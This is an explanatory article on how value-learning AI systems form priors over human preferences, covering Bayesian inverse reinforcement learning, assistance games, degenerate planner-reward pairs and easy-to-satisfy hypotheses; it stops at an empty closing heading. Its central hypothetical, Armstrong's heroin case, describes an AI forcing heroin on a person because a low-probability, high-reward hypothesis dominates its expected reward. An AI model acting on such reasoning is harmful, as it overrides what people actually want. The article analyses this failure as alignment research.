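# Priors over human preferences in AI that learns values, and the problem of degenerate and easy-to-satisfy reward hypotheses

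## How an AI can learn what a person wants from a prior and evidence

A prior over human preferences is a set of probabilities that an AI system assigns to the things a person might want before it has observed that person. The AI revises these probabilities as the person acts, and uses them to choose its own actions. AI alignment researchers study this approach because it would let an AI serve a person's wishes without a programmer having to specify them first. However, some hypotheses about what a person wants are degenerate, meaning that they fit any behaviour and so carry no information about the person. Others, such as "this person wants heroin", are easy to satisfy but harmful to act on if false. An AI that gives such hypotheses too much weight may act on them.

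The case for having an AI learn preferences starts from the fact that people are bad at stating them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the examples of King Midas and a textbook robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, doubts that anyone can write down a good objective just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at finding the right hypothesis in a very large space when it has data. Stuart Russell gave the idea of learning preferences its usual form in 2019 with three principles, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) restate in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: the AI's only objective is to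 realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### Reward functions and Bayes' rule

A reward function, which some authors call a utility function, assigns a number to each outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. People contradict themselves, so they may not have a single true reward function. Shah answers that one could in theory rank every sequence of actions and call a reward function true if it scores the best sequence highest. A commenter replied that "best" is no clearer than "true". Researchers doing formal work mostly assume that a true function exists and study how to find it.

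A reward hypothesis is one candidate for that function. Suppose an AI has to bring someone a drink in the morning and considers two hypotheses. Under R_C the person prefers coffee, so coffee scores 1 and tea scores 0; under R_T the scores are the other way round. The AI has no idea which is right and gives each a probability of one half. That is its prior. Then it sees the person make a cup of coffee. Bayes' rule fixes how far the probabilities should move:

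P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / P(a)

Here a is the action the AI has seen, and P(R) is the prior probability of the hypothesis R. The likelihood, P(a | R), is the probability that the person would do a if R were their reward function. To get P(a), the AI multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every hypothesis and adds up the results. Dividing by P(a) makes the new probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next action.

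A hypothesis gains probability when the person's action was more likely under it than under its rivals taken together, so a false hypothesis can gain probability if it happens to fit the action. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays there whatever the person does, so a designer who wants the AI to be able to discover unusual preferences has to give unusual hypotheses some probability at the outset.

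### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that scores well on it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), define the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and begin by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

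Usually, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give an example with four states in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one state, the expert chooses an action that randomly leads back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of those three states would explain the choice. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the behaviour equally well even as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. Bayesian IRL therefore keeps a probability for every candidate, whereas earlier methods picked one.

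When the evidence cannot distinguish between two candidate reward functions, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which puts most of its weight near zero, suits problems in which most states hardly matter. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, they suggest a distribution with peaks at the high and low ends. For adventure games, they build a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. All of these priors concern the shape of a reward function, such as how many states matter and how rewards cluster, so knowledge of what people tend to want would have to come from somewhere else.

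The method is more limited in practice than in theory. Bajgar and colleagues note that IRL which settles on a single reward function is already used for route-finding in Google Maps and in autonomous driving, while Bayesian versions have mostly worked only on finite problems or those with a few dimensions. Their own method works on a simulated lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and is, by their account, the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels. Nobody has yet computed a posterior over everything a person cares about, so the arguments about human preferences as a whole concern an idealised learner.

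### Noisy rationality

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and the likelihood needs some view of how people turn wants into actions. If the AI assumed that people always choose what is best for them, a single slip would rule out the true hypothesis for good. The usual remedy is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which a person is exponentially more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings:

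P(a | R) ∝ exp(β R(a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options the person had gives a probability. When an action has long-run effects, R(a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take it and choose well from then on.

The number β measures how rational the AI assumes the person is. At β = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the AI learns nothing from the person's choices. As β grows without limit, the person chooses only the best options. In the coffee case with β = 1, someone who prefers coffee makes coffee about 73% of the time, so seeing the person make one cup raises the AI's probability for R_C from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, the same observation raises it to more than 99%.

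It can take several such observations to outweigh the prior. If the AI had started with a probability of only 1% for R_C, one cup at β = 1 would have raised it to just under 3%, and it would have taken five in a row to raise it above one half (to about 60%). At β = 5, a single cup has the same effect as those five. An AI that overestimates a person's rationality therefore updates too strongly on each thing the person does.

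Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the formula can cover many kinds of behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated, and a comparison is a choice between two options. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that its next moves would have scored badly. They justify the formula by deriving it for someone who settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. The greater the distance, the lower β. Psychologists and economists use the same model.

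It is nevertheless a strong assumption. The formula allows only for random mistakes, which average out over many observations. If someone errs in the same direction every time, an AI that relies on the formula will take the error for a preference. Other planners (functions from rewards to behaviour) could allow for such biases, though some pairs of planner and reward function are degenerate and fit the evidence trivially.

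### Assistance games

IRL doesn't specify what the AI should do with what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults in the simple plan of learning a person's reward function and then adopting it. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning would want coffee itself, which is easy to fix by making its goal to get the owner coffee. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

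They propose a game they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later authors mostly call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment. The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world and a parameter θ from a prior, a probability distribution that both players know. θ determines the human's reward function, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward from that function.

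In this original version, θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preference can differ from round to round. The whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins, so the assistant's behaviour cannot affect it.

The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can still do as well as possible if the robot bases its behaviour only on the current state of the world and its current probabilities for θ. Once the human has stopped giving evidence and the robot acts alone, it should maximise the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

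In the office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. With a uniform prior, the average θ is ½, so 50 of each is worth 50, 90 of either is worth 45 on average, and the robot would make the mixture. But suppose the human first makes two staples, which people in the example do when θ is below ⅓. The average θ falls to ⅙, 90 staples are now worth 75 on average, and the robot makes staples. Averaging is sensible here because the stakes are similar under every hypothesis, but it also makes a hypothesis's influence depend on the size of its rewards as well as its probability.

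Sometimes the prior decides the outcome whatever the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two block shapes together, with only the person knowing which. At one point the next block must go at the side if the person wants the first shape, while side and top are equally good for the second. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone and makes practically no errors. A block at the side is then practically certain if the person wants the first shape and has probability ½ if they want the second, so it doubles the odds of the first. If the robot began with a probability of 20% for the first shape, it ends at 33% and completes the second. A block on top would practically rule out the first shape. So if the starting probability is below one third, a person who wants the first shape has no move that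 will stop the robot from building the second.

Lazarski and Fisac remove the trap by changing the likelihood while keeping the same prior. Their robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Under this assumption, a person who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, so if the person puts it at the side, the robot can rule out the second shape.

### The heroin case

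Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, argues that the choice of likelihood is nearly the whole problem. He calls the assumption that links behaviour to preferences a bridging law, or bridging assumption. Assistance games typically assume that the human knows their true reward function and is noisily rational. Armstrong argues that, under this assumption, the AI has the option of drugging the human with heroin, and that this can be the best option by the AI's own standard. Shah disputes this conclusion for an AI that plays an assistance game.

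A simplified version of the case has two hypotheses. The person does not want heroin under R_N and does want it under R_H. The AI can either give ordinary help, such as cooking or answering letters, or give the person heroin. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| The AI's action | Reward if R_N is true (the person does not want heroin) | Reward if R_H is true (the person wants heroin) |
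|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 1 | 1 |
| Giving heroin | −10 | 100 |

Ordinary help is mildly useful whether R_N or R_H is true. Giving the person heroin does serious harm if R_N is true, but if R_H is true, it brings more reward than any amount of cooking could, with very little effort from the AI. Almost everyone would say that R_N describes nearly all people, but the AI has only its prior and what it observes to judge by.

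The case raises three questions. How much prior probability does R_H get, given that the common ways of choosing a prior don't depend on whether a hypothesis is harmful? How does that probability, multiplied by a reward of 100, affect what the AI does? And how does the probability change as evidence comes in, when some of that evidence may be the behaviour of a person the AI has already given heroin?

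## Degenerate reward hypotheses and why simplicity does not exclude them

An AI can learn from behaviour only if different reward functions predict different behaviour. A constant reward function, which gives every outcome the same number, predicts no particular behaviour. If nothing a person does affects their reward, every policy is optimal, including whichever one the AI observes. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that someone with a constant reward function may do anything, so they may happen to act exactly like someone with ordinary wants.

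Skanda Vaidyanath's review of Ng and Russell's paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes their attempts to exclude this solution. They first considered requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. This excludes the constant function but still allows functions with rewards arbitrarily close to zero. They then looked for the function that maximizes the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty for large rewards. They added the penalty because they regarded small rewards as simpler. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, and above a certain threshold the method returns zero reward everywhere. A preference for simplicity that is slightly too strong therefore brings back the degenerate solution.

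Constant reward functions are easier to reject if we assume noisy rationality. Someone with a constant reward function would then choose at random, so any particular set of three yes-or-no choices would have a probability of 1/8. If a reward function instead favours each of the three chosen options by one point, and β = 5, the probability of those choices is about 98%. Three choices shift the odds against the constant function by a factor of nearly 8, and repeated observations soon make its probability negligible.

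This works only because the formula fixes the planner, meaning the way people turn rewards into actions. An AI that assumes noisy rationality interprets systematic mistakes as preferences. To recognise them as mistakes, it has to be uncertain about the planner as well as the reward function. Degenerate hypotheses then become possible again, and no amount of observation can rule them out.

### Planner-reward pairs

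Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of observing behavior, they suppose that the AI already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The AI must still split π into a reward function that it should serve and a planner whose mistakes it should correct.

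Each day, a person decides whether to have coffee at breakfast, go for a run after work and smoke a cigarette in the evening. They have the coffee, skip the run and smoke the cigarette, so π is yes, no, yes. Their friends would say that they want to have the coffee, go for the run and stop smoking, but lack the willpower for the last two. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality like these. They also construct three degenerate pairs that fit the same behaviour.

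The indifferent planner, p_π, returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. In this example, it always returns yes, no, yes. Since the reward function makes no difference, the planner can be paired with the simplest one, which is zero everywhere. On this account, the person wants nothing and acts out of habit.

The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann pair it with a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for the action the person's policy π prescribes and 0 for any other. Under this pair, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they already do.

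The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with the reward −R_π. Under this pair, the person wants to avoid every action they take.

| Choice | What the person does | Reasonable reward | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee at breakfast | Yes | yes 1, no 0 | yes 0, no 0 | yes 1, no 0 | yes −1, no 0 |
| A run after work | No | yes 1, no 0 | yes 0, no 0 | yes 0, no 1 | yes 0, no −1 |
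| A cigarette in the evening | Yes | yes 0, no 1 | yes 0, no 0 | yes 1, no 0 | yes −1, no 0 |
| Total the person gets | | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Best possible total | | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, but they would lead an AI to act very differently. With the reasonable reward function, it would encourage the run and help the person to stop smoking. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With R_π, the person already gets the highest possible score, so the AI would keep them supplied with cigarettes. With −R_π, it would take away both the coffee and the cigarettes and send the person out to run.

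### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The argument that simplicity cannot pick out the reasonable pair has four premises. The first is that for every policy and every reward function R, some planner p maps R to that policy. This is true because an indifferent planner can output the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore does not restrict R without an assumption about p.

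In Bayesian terms, the AI needs the likelihood of the policy under each reward function, and it has to average over planners to get it:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This expression is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

This ambiguity differs from two kinds that Amin and Singh had already described. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the person's preferences unchanged. The second arises when two reward functions recommend the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. An AI can resolve it by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. If the agent may be irrational, watching it in more environments need not help, since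 the three degenerate pairs fit whatever the agent does in each.

Knowing the type of bias is not always enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that don't discount future rewards exponentially, as many behavioural scientists think people don't. Skalse and Abate find that, in general, these agents' behaviour still doesn't contain enough information about the reward function to identify the best policy for it.

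### The half-maximal regret bound

If the AI can't exclude any reward function, there is a limit to how well it can guard against being wrong. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the reward lost by following π instead of the best policy for R:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Here V^π_R is the total reward, measured by R, that π can expect to collect, and V*_R is the same total for the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues, who studied corrupted reward signals, a lower bound that applies to every policy π the AI might follow:

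max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

The left-hand side is the most that π could lose, whatever the true reward function is. The right-hand side is half the most that any policy could lose on any reward function.

Suppose the AI makes the three daily choices on the person's behalf and each option is worth something between −1 and 1. Its largest possible loss is 2 per choice, or 6 in all, which happens if every option it picks is worth −1 and every option it rejects is worth 1. If it tosses a coin for each choice, its expected reward is midway between the values of the two options, so its expected loss is at most 1 per choice, or 3 in all. That is exactly half of 6, so by this standard no amount of reasoning can do better than tossing a coin.

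The bound assumes that every reward function within the range is still possible. If the AI knew only that the person likes coffee at least as much as going without it, it could avoid all regret on that choice. The bound also concerns the worst case, where the reward function is the one that suits the AI's policy least, however improbable that function is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but the inequality guarantees only half the maximum. The bound is mainly useful for showing that an AI needs some prior, and the obvious candidate is a preference for simple explanations.

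### Simple descriptions of degenerate pairs

In most areas of learning, a preference for simplicity is enough to escape results like these. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but the simplest usually predicts the next point well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior typically makes an object's probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is that length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability.

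The second premise is that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. In any compatible pair (p, R), applying p to R produces the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner ignores its input and returns π, and the zero reward function is trivial to add. For the greedy pair, R_π returns 1 if the action is the one π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the planner is a short loop that searches for the highest reward. Putting a minus sign on both the greedy planner and R_π gives the anti-greedy pair.

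If these additions cost at most c bits, every compatible pair (p, R) satisfies

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. The reasonable pair can therefore be at most c bits shorter than any of them, while the inequality puts no limit on how much longer it can be.

The third premise concerns the pair formed by negating both the planner and the reward in the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). In the example, −R describes someone who dislikes coffee and running and likes to smoke. This person succeeds in skipping the run and having the cigarette, and their one mistake is to drink coffee every morning. Two minus signs turn either pair into the other, so their lengths differ by at most c bits. However, an AI that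 acted on −R would work against everything the person wants.

### Whether the reasonable pair is complicated

The fourth premise is that the reasonable pair is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. They note that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the problem, because someone could then write an algorithm to search for pairs that meet it.

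They first point out that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes the same mistake at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

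They also argue that this detail goes beyond what the policy contains, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Settling on one pair requires choosing among such judgements.

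Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. The best-developed attempt in economics, revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it would imply that the person in the example prefers smoking.

If the conjecture is true and the shortest reasonable pair is 1,000 bits longer than the indifferent pair, the simplicity prior makes the indifferent pair 2^1,000 times as probable. Both pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so this ratio never changes, however long the AI watches.

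### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long, though the designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable. Translating between two languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no accepted definition of a natural programming language for this purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low in it. This is vague, but in any ordinary programming language the additions amount to a few lines, so the second and third premises don't depend on choosing an unusual language.

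A prior that also penalises long running times doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent planner runs π once and ignores everything else, so it takes about as long as π itself. The greedy pair looks slower because its planner has to run π again for every action it compares. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner can avoid this extra work if it receives the reward function's program rather than just its outputs. It can then detect that the program is a wrapper around π and run π once.

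Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair fails too. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, while the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures of them. In the example, the indifferent planner with zero reward could account for the coffee and the run, and the greedy planner with R_π for the cigarette. In a forum discussion of the paper, Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three standard pairs. He expects that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place, and that a designer who had excluded them all would have specified the right pair by hand.

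### Kokotajlo's objection

In a forum reply to the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length but argues that Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown that the reasonable pair is longer. He raises the possibility that the reasonable pair, p and R, is the shortest way to generate the person's policy, π. If so, the shortest program for π writes down p and R and then applies p to R. Each degenerate pair contains a program for π, so it would contain p and R as well as its own additions. A search through pairs in order of length would therefore reach the reasonable pair first.

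This hypothesis is consistent with the second and third premises, because both allow the reasonable pair to be a few bits shorter than its rivals. Under a simplicity prior, even a 20-bit advantage makes a pair about a million times as probable. "Comparable complexity" in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense therefore does not imply comparable probability, and their conclusion depends on the conjecture.

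Kokotajlo also objects to the arguments for the conjecture. The complexity of the reasonable pair is weak evidence, because human behaviour is complicated and the shortest program for it must be too. The pair also contains more information than the policy, a claim that *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This inequality is correct whenever some policy has more than one possible explanation, but it means only that someone who knows the policy is still uncertain about the pair. It doesn't show that the reasonable pair has a longer description than the degenerate pairs, which also contain information that the policy lacks.

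Kokotajlo added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. One could instead posit an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens. That explanation is also at most slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, while an AI that can already predict a person perfectly still has to decide what the person wants. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires the right division between laws and initial conditions.

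A commenter in the same discussion pointed out a more important difference. Physicists can observe how the laws of nature act on a vast number of different states. A person's planner has only one input, that person's reward function, which nobody observes directly, and nobody can replace it with another to see how the behaviour changes. This makes it much harder to separate a planner from a reward function than to separate laws from initial conditions.

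Armstrong defends the conjecture mainly by arguing that the reasonable pair contains a lot of complex information about the person's mistakes, since it determines how far they fall short of their own goals in every situation. Unless a short program can compute this information from the policy, the reasonable pair must be considerably longer than the policy. He admits that such a program might exist but takes the failure to find one as evidence against it. Kokotajlo thinks this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, because if Kokotajlo's own hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the information about mistakes.

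Neither side has a proof, and Kokotajlo doubts his own hypothesis. He expects better theories of the mind to divide it into many parts, leaving people to argue about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on. Another commenter would be astonished if human behaviour came from a reward function in the head that people try to maximise. The disagreements about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann cite also count against Kokotajlo's hypothesis. If two cultures divide the same behaviour differently into wants and mistakes, the shortest program can match at most one of those divisions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that people attribute preferences to one another in order to satisfy them, and that a plausible attribution for this purpose need not be simple. The conjecture is therefore more likely to be true than false, though the formal results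 don't establish it.

Another suggestion from the discussion was to use what people say about themselves. The person in the example says that they want to stop smoking, but speaking is also behaviour, so π includes it and R_π rewards the person for saying those words. The AI can treat the statement as evidence against R_π only if it assumes that people tend to tell the truth about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since observation alone can't establish them.

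### Flat and maximum-entropy priors

If a simplicity prior favours the wrong hypotheses, a designer might prefer a prior that favours none. A flat prior gives every hypothesis the same probability. A maximum-entropy prior is the most uncertain distribution consistent with what the designer already knows. With a finite list of hypotheses and no other knowledge, the two are the same.

When the planner is unknown, a flat prior over planners prevents the AI from learning anything about the reward function. There are eight possible policies for the three daily choices. If every planner is equally probable, then for any reward function, exactly one planner in eight returns the observed policy of yes, no, yes. The likelihood of that policy is 1/8 under every reward function, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the prior over reward functions is also flat, each function has the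 same probability as its negative. The average reward of every action is then zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another.

A flat prior does better when the designer fixes the planner, because behaviour can then exclude some reward functions. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) work with the set of reward functions that can explain an expert's demonstrations. Because these reward functions may recommend different policies in a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli propose a rule that selects an average. This average is informative to the extent that the demonstrations and the assumed planner have narrowed the set.

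A flat prior also gives poor predictions about situations the AI hasn't observed. In a forum discussion about how an AI's goals might extend to new situations, one participant objected that most possible utility functions reach their maximum in a universe without people, such as one filled with clouds of hydrogen and radiation. Someone who had never met a human and used a maximum-entropy prior would have very confidently predicted that humans don't want to survive. Requiring the functions to match observed behaviour wouldn't help much, because the functions that did would still be close to random in other situations.

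Suppose human survival depends on 20 conditions, such as breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and a randomly chosen reward function is equally likely to favour or oppose each one, independently of the others. Only about one function in a million (1 in 2^20) favours all 20. The figures are illustrative, but the proportion halves with each added condition. A prior that looks neutral about each condition can therefore be nearly certain, wrongly, that humans do not favour all of them.

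The other participant replied that maximum entropy is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing, but that they should not stop there. This is fair, but designers do know something about people, and a maximum-entropy prior includes that knowledge only if they supply it. They also have to decide what the prior should be flat over. In the office-supplies example, a prior that is flat in θ, the value of a paperclip, assigns probability 1/3 to values of θ below 1/3. A prior that is flat in θ² assigns those values probability 1/9. Neutrality gives no reason to choose θ over θ², just as simplicity does not determine which programming language to use.

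Neither a flat prior nor a simplicity prior depends on how much harm an AI would do by acting on a false hypothesis. If R_N and R_H are the only hypotheses, a flat prior gives R_H, the hypothesis that the person wants heroin, a probability of one half. A simplicity prior gives shorter hypotheses higher probability, and "this person wants heroin" is far shorter than a full account of what anyone cares about. Combined with the indifferent planner, R_H fits the behaviour of someone who has never touched the drug, and it adds only a few bits to the description.

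The degenerate hypotheses don't protect the person from this, even if they hold nearly all of the probability. If an AI maximises the probability-weighted average of the reward functions, the zero function adds nothing to that average whatever the AI does, and R_π and −R_π cancel out to the extent that they are equally probable. The AI's choice then depends on the remaining hypotheses, including short ones such as R_H.

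## Easy-to-satisfy hypotheses and how a small probability can decide the action

A short hypothesis such as R_H can determine what an AI does because, if it is true, the AI can get a lot of reward for very little work. In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah called rewards like "the human loves heroin" easy to satisfy. More exactly, a hypothesis is easy to satisfy if, compared with its rivals and on a scale they all share, the AI can score highly on it using little time and few resources.

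A high score matters only if the AI can help bring it about. In the discussion under Armstrong's post *Heroin model*, a commenter imagined a person who wants the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second. This wish is already satisfied, so it gives the AI no reason to act, however probable the hypothesis is. The same commenter pointed out that an addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply. That wish would be hard to satisfy in full, but the AI would still have a reason to hand over what it has. The AI's choice therefore depends on how much reward it can add to what it would otherwise achieve. In the heroin case, it can earn 99 more than ordinary help would if R_H is true, but no action earns more reward than ordinary help if R_N is true.

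A hypothesis can be easy to satisfy without being degenerate. If people are noisily rational, R_H predicts that the person will look for heroin, so turning heroin down is evidence against R_H. The zero reward function is degenerate, but the AI can gain nothing on it. An easy-to-satisfy hypothesis can also be harmless if false. Acting on "this person would like a glass of water" takes almost no effort, and a mistake does no damage. "This person wants their house taken apart and rebuilt across town" would be both harmful if false and hard to satisfy. A hypothesis's probability depends on the prior and the evidence, not on how much reward is available.

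### Probability times stakes

An AI that maximises expected reward weights each hypothesis by its probability, as the robot did with paperclips and staples. If p is the probability of R_H, the payoffs in the heroin case give:

Giving heroin: −10 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 110p − 10

Ordinary help: 1 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 1

Giving heroin has the higher expected reward when 110p is greater than 11, or when p is above 10%. The prior alone can put p above 10%, before the AI has observed the person. A flat prior puts p at 50%, and a simplicity prior would put it at 11% even if R_H took three more bits to describe than R_N.

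The threshold depends on two quantities. Let G be what the AI gains by giving heroin if R_H is true (here 99), and L what it loses if R_H is false (here 11). The AI gives heroin when

p > L / (L + G)

If heroin were worth 1,000 instead of 100 under R_H, the threshold would fall to about 1.1%. If it were worth a million, a probability of one in 91,000 would be enough. For any probability above zero, some reward is large enough to make the AI act on the hypothesis, so a designer can't make a hypothesis safe just by giving it a low probability.

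Armstrong (2020) points out in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that probabilities and weights play the same role for an agent that will learn nothing more about which reward function is right. At p = 20%, the AI behaves exactly as if it were certain of a single reward function that gives 1 for ordinary help and 12 for heroin. This reward function matches neither hypothesis about the person. The AI's uncertainty doesn't protect the person by itself, because averaging over the hypotheses still gives the AI a definite goal.

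It is often right to act on a small probability. A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has meningitis will give antibiotics at once, because delay may be fatal if the patient has it, and the drugs do little harm otherwise. But the doctor knows roughly how bad meningitis is compared with an unnecessary course of antibiotics, while the figure of 100 for heroin isn't based on any comparable knowledge.

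Armstrong's example in *Heroin model* shows that an AI's action can depend on the size of the rewards as well as the probabilities of the hypotheses. Before his AI learns anything about people, it assigns a probability of 45% to the hypothesis that the person strongly prefers to avoid heroin, and another 45% to a milder version. Forcing heroin on the person scores −2 and −1 under these hypotheses, and leaving them alone scores 2 and 1. Even if the remaining 10% all went to the hypothesis that the person loves heroin, under which forcing it scores 2 and holding back scores −2, the expected reward would be −1.15 for forcing it and 1.15 for holding back, so the AI would hold back. But if the scores under that last hypothesis were 14 and −14, the AI would force heroin on the person, even with the probabilities unchanged.

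### Why the hypotheses need a common scale

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it changes how much influence the function has in a mixture. If we divide R_H by 100, heroin scores 1 and ordinary help 0.01. The AI now gives heroin only if p is above 92%, rather than 10%.

The same difficulty arises when economists compare people. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, their separate utility functions give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's, because the unit of each function is arbitrary, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes the same problem for an AI that is unsure which ethical theory is right. If one theory's values are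 in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", adding them gives the second theory undue weight.

Noisy rationality doesn't supply the missing unit, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward. A person with more at stake does choose more consistently, but someone whose rewards are twice as large and whose β is half as large behaves identically. Fixing β for everyone would set a scale, but that scale would be assumed rather than inferred from behavior.

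Adding a constant to a reward function usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every action as long as the action doesn't affect the probability of the hypothesis. The discussion of *Heroin model* identified an exception, which is hypotheses in which the person's reward function depends on what the AI does. One example is "if the AI gives the person heroin, their reward function is U₁, and otherwise it is U₂". A commenter noted that subtracting 1,000 from U₁ would not change the person's behaviour, because the person doesn't decide whether the AI gives them heroin, but it could reverse the AI's choice. Armstrong agreed that some normalisation, a rule for putting reward functions on one scale, has to come before any comparison. The commenter suggested checking whether the person ever tries to cause or prevent the event that separates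 the two branches. If they don't, the commenter proposed, the AI should set the branches so that it has no reason to affect the event either.

### Range and variance normalisation

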